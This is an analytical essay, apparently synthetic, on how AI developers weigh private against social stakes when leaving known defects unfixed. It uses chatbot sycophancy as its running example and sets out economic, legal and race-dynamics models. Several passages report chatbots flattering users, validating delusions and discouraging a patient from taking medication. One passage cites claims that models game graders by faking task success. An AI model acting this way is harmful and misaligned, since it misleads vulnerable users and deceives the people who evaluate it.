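# Private and social stakes in judging whether an AI defect is low-stakes

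## What does it mean to call an AI defect low-stakes, and for whom?

AI developers release systems with defects they already know about. A defect is a recurring behaviour that the developer did not intend or would not defend. Since time and money are limited, developers rank the known defects and fix some now, some later and some never. A developer that leaves one alone may say that the stakes were low, and this is often a good reason. But a defect that does the developer little harm can be ruinous for someone else, and whether such a defect is low-stakes depends on whose losses are counted.

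An example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own good. Nobody seems to have built it deliberately. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found it to be widespread among AI assistants. They thought it probably came in part from training on human judgments, because people who compare answers tend to favour the flattering ones.

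Sycophancy looks harmless from the developer's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Yet participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the models more and were more inclined to use them again. Some users find the flattery annoying, and OpenAI withdrew an especially gushing version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025. But at ordinary levels, sycophancy costs the developer very little and may well bring in money.

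*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British patient in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, slept about five hours in six nights, and had long, intense conversations with ChatGPT about his spiritual awakening. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT's reply included the words "You're not broken. You're expanding". Other replies discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused it, and the doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act.

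It is unclear how much of this the chatbot caused. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. Some of its replies were sensible, such as telling the patient to get some sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Its role in his refusal of medication is harder to dismiss, because he gave its advice as a reason. He also reports that a different model, given the same prompt, suggested seeing a doctor. That is one anecdote, but it suggests the behaviour was avoidable. OpenAI's direct commercial loss was that one customer now uses the product less.

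Cases like his barely register in a count of complaints. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, a 2026 analysis of user discussions, found that delusions linked to sycophancy made up about 2.56% of what users discussed. That figure is a poor guide to how many people were harmed, but a team that ranked problems by volume would put this one near the bottom. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. A sample chosen this way cannot show how common the harm is, but it does show that a trait most users shrug off was pervasive in the most severe cases.

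### Costs that miss the developer

Economists distinguish private costs from social costs. The private stakes of a defect are what it costs its developer in lost customers, damages, fines, repair and reputation. The social stakes are what it costs everyone, including the developer. A cost that falls on people outside the transaction between seller and customer is an externality. In the textbook case of pollution, which Helbling uses in *Externalities*, a factory owner weighs the factory's own costs and profits but ignores the neighbours' medical bills, which make the total cost of production higher than the private cost.

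Sycophancy has externalities. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with people who used a non-sycophantic model, those who used a sycophantic one were about 25% more certain that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The researchers measured intentions, not actual apologies. But if people act on those intentions, part of the harm falls on the friend or spouse they quarrelled with, who did not use the chatbot.

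The deluded user's case is different because he is the customer. Normally a product that hurts its buyers loses them, so the seller has a reason to fix it. This incentive fails when users do not foresee a harm or cannot act on it. Economists call such a misjudged harm an "internality". Allcott and Sunstein, an economist and a legal scholar, define internalities as "costs we impose on ourselves" by acting against our own interest.

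Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley criticised this idea in an exchange with Allcott and Sunstein, which GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015) summarises. They warned against letting regulators control consumers for their own good because of some deficiency in the consumers, when the market itself has not failed. The worry is fair for chatbots. A person may simply enjoy a flattering companion, and an outsider who objects may be presenting a matter of taste as harm.

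That argument has less force against delusion, because a user need not reason badly to become deluded. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even this ideal reasoner can spiral into confident error when the chatbot is sycophantic. This can happen even if the chatbot never states a falsehood, or if the user knows that it may be sycophantic. The result comes from a simple mathematical model, not a survey of real people, but it undercuts the assumption that only foolish users are at risk.

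Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, had no history of mental illness. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that over some 300 hours, ChatGPT's replies convinced him that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula, and that the delusion lasted about three weeks. Futurism counted more than 50 times that he asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion; one reply was that he was "not even remotely crazy". A buyer who repeatedly asks whether a product is misleading him, and gets a misleading answer, has an information problem of the kind that even opponents of paternalism usually accept as a market failure.

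Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, repeatedly and in detail. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole conversation, told Nolan that the replies were largely generic, with advice about personalisation settings, and that nobody escalated the case to the team responsible for user safety. The support staff had in effect handled a man's breakdown as a question about settings. OpenAI answered that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the system responds to people in distress.

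### What an unfixed defect is evidence of

Unfixed defects matter to a larger dispute about whether developers will correct dangerous AI before it does irreparable damage. In August 2019 Rohin Shah (not the psychiatrist of the case report), then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, gave the optimistic answer in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that survivable failures would come before catastrophic ones could. People would then learn from the failures rather than "just hack around it" and redeploy. He guessed, very roughly, at a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from those already worried about the long term. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, wrote that his optimism rested mainly on his expectations that progress would be gradual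 and that researchers would correct problems.

The opposing view, which might be called tolerated-failure pessimism, is that people will see the dangerous failures in advance but accept them because of competitive pressure. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, put a version of it to Rohin Shah, and he found it "somewhat untrue".

Suppose a developer knows of a defect and leaves it in place for a year. The pessimist sees this as a small-scale version of the disaster. The optimist can reply that developers fix what matters, and this defect did not matter much. Whether the reply works depends on whose stakes the optimist means. If they are the developer's, the optimist is predicting only that companies fix the defects that hurt companies. Every pessimist already believes that, and it doesn't reassure people who could be hurt by defects that don't hurt a company. If they are everyone's, the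 reply is a real defence, but somebody has to show that the total harm was small compared with the cost of fixing the defect, and the developer's decision not to fix it doesn't prove that.

Rohin Shah made the stronger, social form of the claim, using unfair AI systems as his example. Researchers had noticed the unfairness and studied it extensively, while companies kept the systems running. He called this "the correct decision from a societal perspective" because the benefits outweighed the harm. Weighing benefits against harms across society is the right kind of argument, but he was speaking in conversation and gave no figures. The people who benefit from such a system are also not always the people it treats unfairly.

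His reason for doubting the competitive story concerns only private stakes. He told AI Impacts that extinction would strike the reckless developer too, and no commercial gain could make up for that loss. This reasoning doesn't apply to a defect whose victims are strangers. A developer could neglect sycophancy for years and still fear extinction, so neglect of the smaller harm is weaker evidence about the larger one than pessimists might think. Between these extremes is a wide range of harms that are terrible for many people but survivable for the company, and his argument gives no reason to expect developers to prevent them. *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, a 2023 paper on the side effects of safety work, describes a "dangerous valley" in that range. Because of externalities, a partly improved system can be safe enough that its developer gains by releasing it but still too dangerous for the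 release to benefit society.

He also named the evidence that could change his mind, including historical case studies and analyses of how AI researchers deal with problems in practice. The record of unfixed defects is such evidence, but only if we can tell what each defect means.

### Three verdicts

An unfixed defect can deserve any of three verdicts. Suppose a defect causes $10 million of harm a year, and the developer bears $500,000 of it through refunds, legal bills and lost business.

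- **Justified acceptance** is leaving a defect unfixed when the fix would cost society more than the defect does. Perhaps the only known fix is to stop the chatbot from discussing personal matters at all, and users would lose help worth $20 million to them. Then everyone together is better off with the defect.
- **Ordinary neglect** is leaving a socially costly defect unfixed because others bear the cost, whatever rivals do. Here the fix takes $2 million of engineering and has no other drawback. Society would come out $8 million ahead and the developer $1.5 million behind, so the developer does nothing. It would do nothing if it were the only chatbot company on earth.
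- **Competitive tolerance** is leaving unfixed a socially costly defect that the firm would fix if its rivals had to fix it too. The engineering costs just $300,000, which the developer would gladly pay to save $500,000. But a less flattering chatbot would also lose it $3 million in profit to competitors whose products still flatter. Bind all of them to the same fix, and the customers have no more flattering rival to go to.

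From outside, all three cases look the same, because in each a known defect remains unfixed. Of the three, the tolerated-failure pessimist predicts only competitive tolerance. Ordinary neglect also counts against the optimist, since it means that developers leave alone things that matter, but it isn't evidence of a race. (Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, lists both externalities and competition among the pressures towards unsafe deployment, and either can act without the other.) An agreement among rivals to fix the defect together would end competitive tolerance but not ordinary neglect, because in that case none of them wants to pay for the fix anyway.

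A verdict that a defect is low-stakes also applies to a particular remedy, and arguments about AI defects often switch from one remedy to another. Rohin Shah argued that companies need not withdraw unfair systems *while the repair is under way*. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that they may skip the repair.

Sometimes a defect has no good fix. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the visible misbehaviour of present models mainly to poor training incentives, which reward the appearance of success on tasks that graders cannot easily check. The post adds that the techniques one might have hoped would fix this do not work in practice, and that the problem would eventually be catastrophic if it stayed unsolved. Such a defect may persist simply because it is hard to fix, without anyone deciding to tolerate it. The developer must then decide whether to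 restrict or withdraw the system, and the three verdicts apply to that decision.

### Christiano's technical sense of "low-stakes"

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also use "low-stakes" in a sense that has little to do with anyone's finances. In 2021 Paul Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. In such a situation, no single decision or short run of decisions can do irreversible damage, such as taking control away from humans. Christiano made this assumption to have a simpler problem to work on first. Under it, a system may behave badly for a while in new circumstances, but retraining will correct it before the losses grow large.

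The formal version considers a sequence of T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the value of the outcome, assuming good behaviour from then on, and let k be the number of decisions made before retraining on new data takes effect. The goal is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to at most the order of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T increases. The bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. A very popular chatbot may not meet this condition, because k includes every reply the model produces before an update arrives.

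A defect can meet this definition comfortably and still do great harm in total. Christiano's condition ensures that there is time to correct a fault, but it gives nobody a motive to do so. The bound assumes that somebody keeps retraining the model, and whoever triages defects may decide not to. If a neglected defect does an average harm of h per decision, the total harm after T decisions is hT, which grows linearly. Suppose ρ = 1, k = 100 and h = 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the neglected defect has done as much damage as the bound allows after 100 million decisions, and ten times as much as the bound allows after 10 billion.

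Retraining also needs a good objective. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting because it isolates the problem of finding one. If the objective is users' approval, and users prefer flattery, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did, each round of retraining can preserve or deepen the sycophancy. Christiano warned that a world in which every decision is low-stakes could still be very risky, since things might get worse in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which people understand. A piece that is tiny compared with the whole can still be enormous for the person it affects. A death after a chatbot conversation is irreversible for the person who died, but it would hardly register in ρ, which is measured on a scale that extends to the future of humanity.

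## How can a defect cost society much and its developer little?

A company can have sound commercial reasons to leave a harmful defect alone even if it has no competitors. Suppose a defect does harm H a year, counting everybody's losses. The developer bears only a fraction s of that harm, its internalised share, through refunds, damages, cancelled subscriptions and the like. A fix takes engineering work that costs E. It may also destroy something of value, V, because the repaired product does less or users lose a feature they liked. Part of V is the developer's own lost profit, π. Then:

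- the developer fixes the defect when sH > E + π;
- society gains from the fix when H > E + V.

In an example with invented annual figures, a defect does $100 million of harm. Fixing it takes $5 million of engineering and destroys $10 million of value, of which $4 million is the developer's profit and the rest is a loss to users. The fix costs society $15 million and prevents $100 million of harm, so it is plainly worth making. It costs the developer $9 million, and whether it is worthwhile for the developer depends on the developer's share of the harm.

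| Total harm | Developer's loss if it leaves the defect | What the developer does | What is best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $5m (a 5% share) | Leaves it | Fix it |
| $100m | $10m (a 10% share) | Fixes it | Fix it |
| $8m | $0.8m (a 10% share) | Leaves it | Leave it |
| $8m | $20m (after bad press) | Fixes it | Leave it |

At a share of 5% this is ordinary neglect, and the developer has no rival to blame for it. The $8 million defect is a case of justified acceptance, until journalists take it up and it threatens to cost the company $20 million. The company then makes a fix that leaves society $7 million worse off. (This assumes that most of the $20 million goes to somebody else, for instance in settlements, or as money that customers spend on other things. If the value simply vanished, it would belong in the total harm.)

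A developer that bears 5% of the harm won't act until the harm reaches $180 million a year, while a fix is worthwhile for society at anything above $15 million. With these figures, the two thresholds meet when the developer bears 60% of the harm. If it bore more, it would repair some defects that are better left alone, because it ignores the $6 million that users would lose from the fix.

### Where the rest of the harm goes

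Some of the harm falls on people who are not customers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the market failures that weaken companies' incentives to reduce risk. Its example is sexual imagery made without the consent of the person shown. The cost of developing an image generator does not include the harm to that person, who is not a customer and so cannot withdraw her business. The report does not estimate how large such uncounted harm is.

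Experts see a similar mismatch across AI risks in general. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of risk over several rounds, in which they could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governance bodies to be the most responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, the economists' term for when those who control a risk do not bear its consequences. These are opinions about who will be harmed, and they cannot be used to set a value of s for any particular company.

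Other harm falls on customers who misjudge it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable versions, so a careful buyer comparing those scores would not have detected the difference.

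The harm can also be too slow for a buyer to notice. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) point to early evidence that people choose AI tools that save them effort now and neglect what long reliance may do to their memory and independence.

A developer may also avoid paying for harm because nobody can trace it to the developer or collect damages. Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, a man's marriage might fail after a chatbot has spent months assuring him that he is right in every quarrel. He may never suspect the chatbot, and if he did, he would struggle to prove that the marriage would otherwise have lasted. The company that trained the model, the company that built the app and the user may also share responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*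 (2026) notes that a developer can argue that somebody else's intervening act broke the chain of causation.

The problem may grow as AI systems take on more work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which automation keeps getting cheaper while human checking stays expensive. Beyond some point, deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational", and hidden failures build up in the output. This result is theoretical, but the mechanism is easy to recognise, since a developer can't be charged for damage that nobody has found.

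Even when harm can be traced to a developer, it can exceed what the victims can collect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American nuclear power, where a 1957 law caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it, and points out that the cap does not limit the harm itself. A developer's assets also limit what victims can collect, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay.

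If half the victims of a defect work out what hurt them, a tenth of those sue, and half of those who sue recover their full losses, the developer pays for 2.5% of the harm. These fractions are guesses, but because they multiply, they don't have to be extreme for the developer's share to be small.

Uncertainty about fault can also make a defect cost its developer more than it costs society. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that, without a method for dividing fault between people and AI systems, either victims go uncompensated or developers face radically unpredictable exposure. In the second case, a developer might pay for harm it did not cause and would then fix too much, like the company in the last row of the table.

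### Don't customers already price in the risk?

One objection to part of this argument is that informed customers pay less for a product that might hurt them. Guerreiro and colleagues build this into the baseline version of their model. For example, a customer who gets $30 of benefit from an AI system and expects $10 of harm will pay no more than $20 for it. The developer loses a dollar of revenue for every dollar of harm its customers expect, so the internalised share of this harm is one. Even without action by a court or regulator, the developer would spend up to $10 a customer to remove the defect.

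When users can see a defect and dislike it, they may pay less for the product, which can put some pressure on the developer. But this requires the users at risk to know that they are at risk. If one user in 10,000 is prone to delusion, the other 9,999 may hear of the danger, correctly conclude that it doesn't apply to them, and go on paying full price. The vulnerable user will do the same if he doesn't know he is vulnerable. Allan Brooks had no psychiatric history before his delusion, so his history gave him no reason to think he was at risk.

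The reply is even weaker for minors. A parent may be paying, or the product may be free, and a price of zero cannot fall to reflect a risk. The parent who might object may never see the conversations. Many countries let children out of contracts that would bind an adult, on the presumption that children can't judge a bargain well, so it would be odd to rely on them to price the risk of a psychological injury.

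A person may understand a product when he signs up, but a crisis can later impair the judgement he would need to notice the harm and stop using it. The British patient in Shah and Morrin's case report now uses ChatGPT less, but this market discipline came only after doctors had detained him.

When Guerreiro and colleagues drop the assumption that users take harm to themselves into account, the customer in the example pays the full $30, so the developer loses nothing by leaving the defect in. Sycophancy may weaken the incentive to repair even further, because a defect that customers like adds to revenue. This increases π in the decision rule, the profit that the developer gives up by fixing the defect.

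### The Learned Hand test

American negligence law contains a test that does not depend on who bears the loss. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier along with five others and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge spilled its cargo of flour into the river and sank. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, who was employed to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, and nobody noticed the leak.

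The barge's owner wanted compensation from the companies whose men had handled the mooring lines, and they answered that the owner was partly at fault. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals decision, Judge Learned Hand agreed with them. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

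B < PL.

Hand imposed the duty because a drifting barge endangers everything around it. L therefore includes injury to other people, and PL is the expected social harm, or H in the decision rule. In the illustration, the burden of $15 million is far less than the expected harm of $100 million, so leaving the defect is negligent whether the developer's own share of the harm is 5% or 10%. If every victim could then recover in full, that share would rise to 100% and the developer would fix the defect.

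The formula's result depends on what B includes. *Operational Agency* (2026), which applies the formula to AI, defines B as the cost and effort of safeguards such as content filters and human oversight. A court that counted only the $5 million of engineering would fault a developer for leaving the $8 million defect, even though fixing it would cost society $15 million. To reach the right result, the court must also count what users lose when the product changes.

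P and L are usually guesswork. *Operational Agency* argues that an AI system's internal risk assessments could supply them, and that an injured person could demand those assessments as evidence. An injured person could presumably also demand a triage list that ranks known defects by likelihood and severity, and use it the same way. That gives a developer reason to take its triage seriously, but also to keep fewer records of it.

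Showing that every other company does the same is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 case in which a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although going without one was common practice. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without one. By the same logic, a developer could not excuse a sycophantic chatbot simply by showing that all chatbots flatter. Industry practice still carries some weight. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will defend themselves by pointing to accepted standards, which have to survive logical scrutiny.

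*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also notes that scholars dispute the formula as a definition of negligence. Hand himself said the algebra might "possibly" make the idea clearer. The court held only that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless there was an excuse for that person's absence. Hand added that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and the court left open what the duty was at night.

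### How economists model the gap

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* models a single developer, so none of its results depend on competition. There are N households, and each can buy an AI system worth u to it. A user expects to suffer harm I from his own use. Each user also imposes an expected harm of x on every household, including those that don't use the system. The developer's exposure to that outside harm is χ times a household's. Guerreiro and colleagues consider the cases χ = 0, where the developer bears none of this harm, and χ = 1, where it bears as much as one household does.

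Informed users will pay u − I. If everyone agrees about the risks, the developer releases the system when

u − I ≥ χx,

while a planner who cared about everyone would release it only when

u − I ≥ (N + χ)x.

When χ = 1, the developer's internalised share of the outside harm is 1/(N + 1). With 999 households and the customer who gets $30 of benefit and $10 of expected harm, the developer releases the system as long as x is no more than $20, while the planner's limit is two cents. At x = $1, each sale creates $20 of net benefit for the buyer and $1,000 of harm to everybody, and the developer still releases the system. If users ignore the harm to themselves, the developer's limit rises to $30 while the planner's stays the same. The developer and planner make the same decision when x is below the planner's limit or above the developer's, and different decisions when it is in between.

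The model exaggerates the gap for real companies, since its unregulated developer faces no lawsuits or bad press. The decision also differs a little from triage, because the developer chooses whether to release, test or withdraw a whole system and cannot repair it. The nearest equivalent in triage is deciding whether to keep a chatbot running with a known defect.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer may choose a limited release to learn about the risks before selling to everyone. They recall that people often found this implausible when they first presented the paper, and they now cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026. But the developer in their model holds back only if the harm it expects *to itself* exceeds the revenue from a sale. A system dangerous enough to threaten its own maker might meet that condition, but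 a flattering chatbot would not, so the model gives no reason to expect the same voluntary caution about sycophancy. Even when the developer runs a test, it enrols too many people, because it ignores most of the test's harm to outsiders and is too optimistic about the results.

The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm done to others. In the model, charging for realised damage works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risks, because the developer then treats everyone's losses as its own. It fails when the developer is more optimistic than society. For example, the law might make the developer pay for all the harm from the $100 million defect, but if the developer sincerely believes the harm will be only $8 million, it won't spend $9 million on the fix. It may change its mind after the first year's bill, but people will already have been hurt.

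A regulator could instead charge in advance for expected harm. But the correct charge depends partly on what the developer believes, which the regulator cannot observe, so a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. Charging for realised damage also has practical limits. Limited liability caps what companies pay, and a regulator may be unable to measure a harm or connect it to a particular model. On that last point, Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view without a formal model. They are unsure whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because victims can seldom trace a harm to a specific design choice.

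Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour direct control. When the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a test group of a set size, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal based on the results. In the model, this produces the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. In an early version of the paper, they instead found that mandatory testing or approval was not enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

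Guerreiro and colleagues' current result also depends on judging every outcome by society's beliefs about the risks and assuming that developers are, if anything, more optimistic than society. If a developer is optimistic because it knows its product better, the same regulator will hold back systems that would have done more good than harm.

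## Would such a defect be tolerated without competition?

A developer with no rivals can still neglect harm to outsiders, as the one that bears only 5% of a $100 million harm does. Competition can separately lead a developer to tolerate a defect it would otherwise have fixed. It can also push a developer to fix a defect, because customers who notice a danger can buy from another company.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats externalities and competition as separate reasons why someone might deploy a dangerous system. On externalities, he compares risky AI releases to carbon emissions, but notes that the comparison is imperfect because a bad enough AI failure would also hurt the people who chose to release the system, perhaps quickly.

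Carlsmith's account of competition is about speed. Effort put into making a system safe can't go into making it more capable, so a company that would have been careful if its position were secure may take more risk to keep up. Its competitors then take more risk too, which puts the first company under pressure again. Any company that won't go along has to drop out. Carlsmith also describes a version in which nobody lowers their standards, but developers that take more risks may grow faster, until the least careful ones have the most powerful systems.

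But he concedes that many industries, such as pharmaceuticals, have first-mover advantages and still don't race to the bottom on safety. Customers, regulators and courts may have raised "the bottom" far enough in pharmaceuticals, and they often also make companies pay for harm to outsiders. This makes the history of other industries hard to interpret. If an industry became safer after a new liability law, the improvement alone doesn't show whether the law corrected neglect or ended a race.

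### Diverted customers

Competition affects triage through the profit a developer would lose by fixing the defect. Suppose the developer bears 10% of the $100 million harm, and the engineering costs $5 million.

| Situation | Profit lost through the fix | Full cost of the fix to the developer | Developer's loss if it leaves the defect | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no rivals | $4m | $9m | $10m | Fixes it |
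| Its rivals keep the defect | $40m | $45m | $10m | Leaves it |
| Its rivals must fix it too | $4m | $9m | $10m | Fixes it |

Without rivals, users who find the repaired chatbot a little cold mostly put up with it. If there are rivals, they can switch to a chatbot that still flatters them, and these lost customers account for $36 million of the developer's $40 million loss. For society, most of that $36 million is a transfer, because it becomes another company's profit. If every company has to make the same fix, the developer's loss falls back to $4 million.

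If the users most prone to delusion leave for a rival with the same defect, the harm moves with them, and one company's fix prevents much less than $100 million of harm. A developer can therefore say, sometimes correctly, that repairing its own product alone would achieve little. Carlsmith mentions a similar temptation, to deploy a system that falls short of one's own standards because competitors' systems will probably be worse. The limited effect of acting alone is a reason for a common rule, but it doesn't show that the defect is minor.

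*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, describes such a race as a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. A company that was certain to be first would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators rewarded it, but a race makes speed more valuable. If one company cuts its spending on safety to finish higher, the others expect to finish lower and cut theirs to catch up. If they all do it, each ends up in about the same place as before with a riskier product, and in the worst case winning is barely worth the effort.

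A collective action problem among companies can be good for everybody else. In a price war, for example, the companies would prefer to stop cutting prices, but customers benefit because they can't. Askell and colleagues therefore count a race on safety as harmful when it pushes safety below both what is best for society and what the companies themselves would prefer. This is nearly the definition of competitive tolerance. Ordinary neglect meets only the first condition, since the companies are content with their level of safety. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer to be safer. As employees of one, they were well placed to know this, but they also had some motive to believe it.

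If competition can do this, it is odd that more industries don't cut corners. In a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell answered that competition pushes safety below the social optimum when the usual incentives are too weak. According to the paper, established industries such as pharmaceuticals already pay for more of the harm they do. In the running example, a developer that bore 46% of the harm would fix the defect even while its rivals kept theirs, because $46 million is more than $45 million.

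The argument also holds only if being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. But a developer can lose customers to rivals regardless of who was first, even years after launch, whenever it removes something that users like and its rivals keep.

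### Are externalities the real cause?

Dafoe (2020) wrote in *AI Governance* that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners when safety comes at the expense of performance. A reader commented that competition often improves safety instead, because people pay extra for safer cars and baby products, and manufacturers advertise their products' safety. The reader agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but thought this was ultimately because of externalities. The reader argued that AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers.

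Dafoe replied that he had meant safety for the developer, and maybe the world, not for a customer choosing a product. Companies will provide safety where it helps them compete. The worry is about safety that does nothing for performance.

He also argued that a contest can increase risk-taking even when people endanger only themselves. He measured competitive pressure by how much a little more investment raises the chance of winning. The increase is small if one competitor is far ahead or luck decides the winner, but it can be large when the competitors are close.

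One of his examples is the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Say two people compete for a prize worth $10 million to each. Any predictable bid below $10 million would lose to a slightly higher one, so the bidders have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, each picks a bid at random, with every amount from zero to $10 million equally likely. A bid of $b million then wins with probability b/10, so its expected winnings equal the bid. Each bidder spends $5 million on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. A coin toss would have given them the same chance of winning without the spending. If the bids are risks to each bidder's own company, the two will take far more risk than they would have agreed to, even if no outsider is harmed.

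The auction still has an externality, as Dafoe acknowledges, because whatever raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers the other's. But the loser misses out on a prize rather than suffering an injury, so a law that made developers pay for every injury would not remove this externality. Competition is therefore a separate cause.

The reader was right that competition matters much more when developers don't pay for the harm. In the running example, the fix costs the developer $9 million, not counting profit lost to rivals. If the developer bears 10% of the harm, losing more than $1 million in profit to rivals is enough to stop the fix. If it bears all of the harm, that loss has to exceed $91 million.

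The reader and another commenter also argued about seat belts, which manufacturers took decades to fit as standard. The reader said customers didn't want them, since only 2% of Ford buyers took the $27 seat-belt option. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the American road safety agency, records instead that one in seven buyers of new Fords ordered belts, and that demand far exceeded the company's expectations. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though by either one, most buyers didn't order belts.

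Ronan attributes some of the reluctance to mistakes, though belts were also uncomfortable and damaged clothes. People commonly believed that they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, but ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Others feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. A buyer who refused a belt for the first reason misjudged a harm to himself. This is a gap in the reader's argument, because competition can reward an unsafe product that harms no outsiders if enough customers are wrong about what is safe.

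Competition can also lead a company to push for improvement. In 1956 Ford ran a campaign to sell cars on their safety, while General Motors tried to discourage seat belts. The campaign was short-lived. The industry said that safety didn't sell, but Ronan disputes this and thinks Ford's retreat set car safety back by almost a decade. Seat belts were easier to introduce than a less flattering chatbot, because Ford could sell them to those who wanted them and leave everyone else's car unchanged.

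Whether competition helps depends on whether customers prefer the safer product. Suppose the customers of the developer that bears only 5% of the harm can see the defect and dislike it, and their leaving for a safer competitor would cost it $6 million in profit. Leaving the defect then costs the developer $11 million instead of $5 million, so competition leads it to make the $9 million fix it would otherwise neglect. Askell and colleagues argue that a company able to keep competitors out would probably have weaker market incentives to be safe, though it would still have some. With sycophancy, customers may well prefer the product with the defect, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery.

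### Releasing too early, and too late

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, separate the two causes by solving a model first with one developer and then with two. The single developer has a system that is unsafe with probability λ, and can either release it now or test it privately and decide next period whether to release it. A safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe system causes a disaster in the period it is released. The disaster costs society D, of which the developer pays L, and the developer then withdraws the system. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one.

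A release has one advantage over a test, which is that it reveals for certain whether the system is safe. If δ is the weight the developer gives to the second period, and both options are profitable, it prefers to release at once when

(1 − λ) − λL + δλ(1 − β)L > 0.

The first two terms are the expected profit from the first period, and the last is the value of learning what the test might have missed. For society, 1 + C replaces 1 and D replaces L. The developer and society therefore agree about every decision if D/L = 1 + C. If consumers gain $2 for each dollar of profit, the developer should pay a third of the harm, because it receives a third of the benefit. If it pays less, it will release systems that are too dangerous.

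Choi and colleagues then add a second developer. If both release at the same time, they split the market equally. If only one releases now and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. User data and the trouble of switching might give it this advantage.

With invented figures, suppose there is a 55% chance that the systems are unsafe, and that they are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The whole market is worth $100 million of profit a period if they are safe, and the liability for a disaster is $100 million. The private test is perfect, the two periods count equally, and a first mover keeps 80% of the market. Each developer can then expect these profits:

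| | The other developer waits | The other developer releases now |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | $22.5m | $9m |
| It releases now | $26m | $17.5m |

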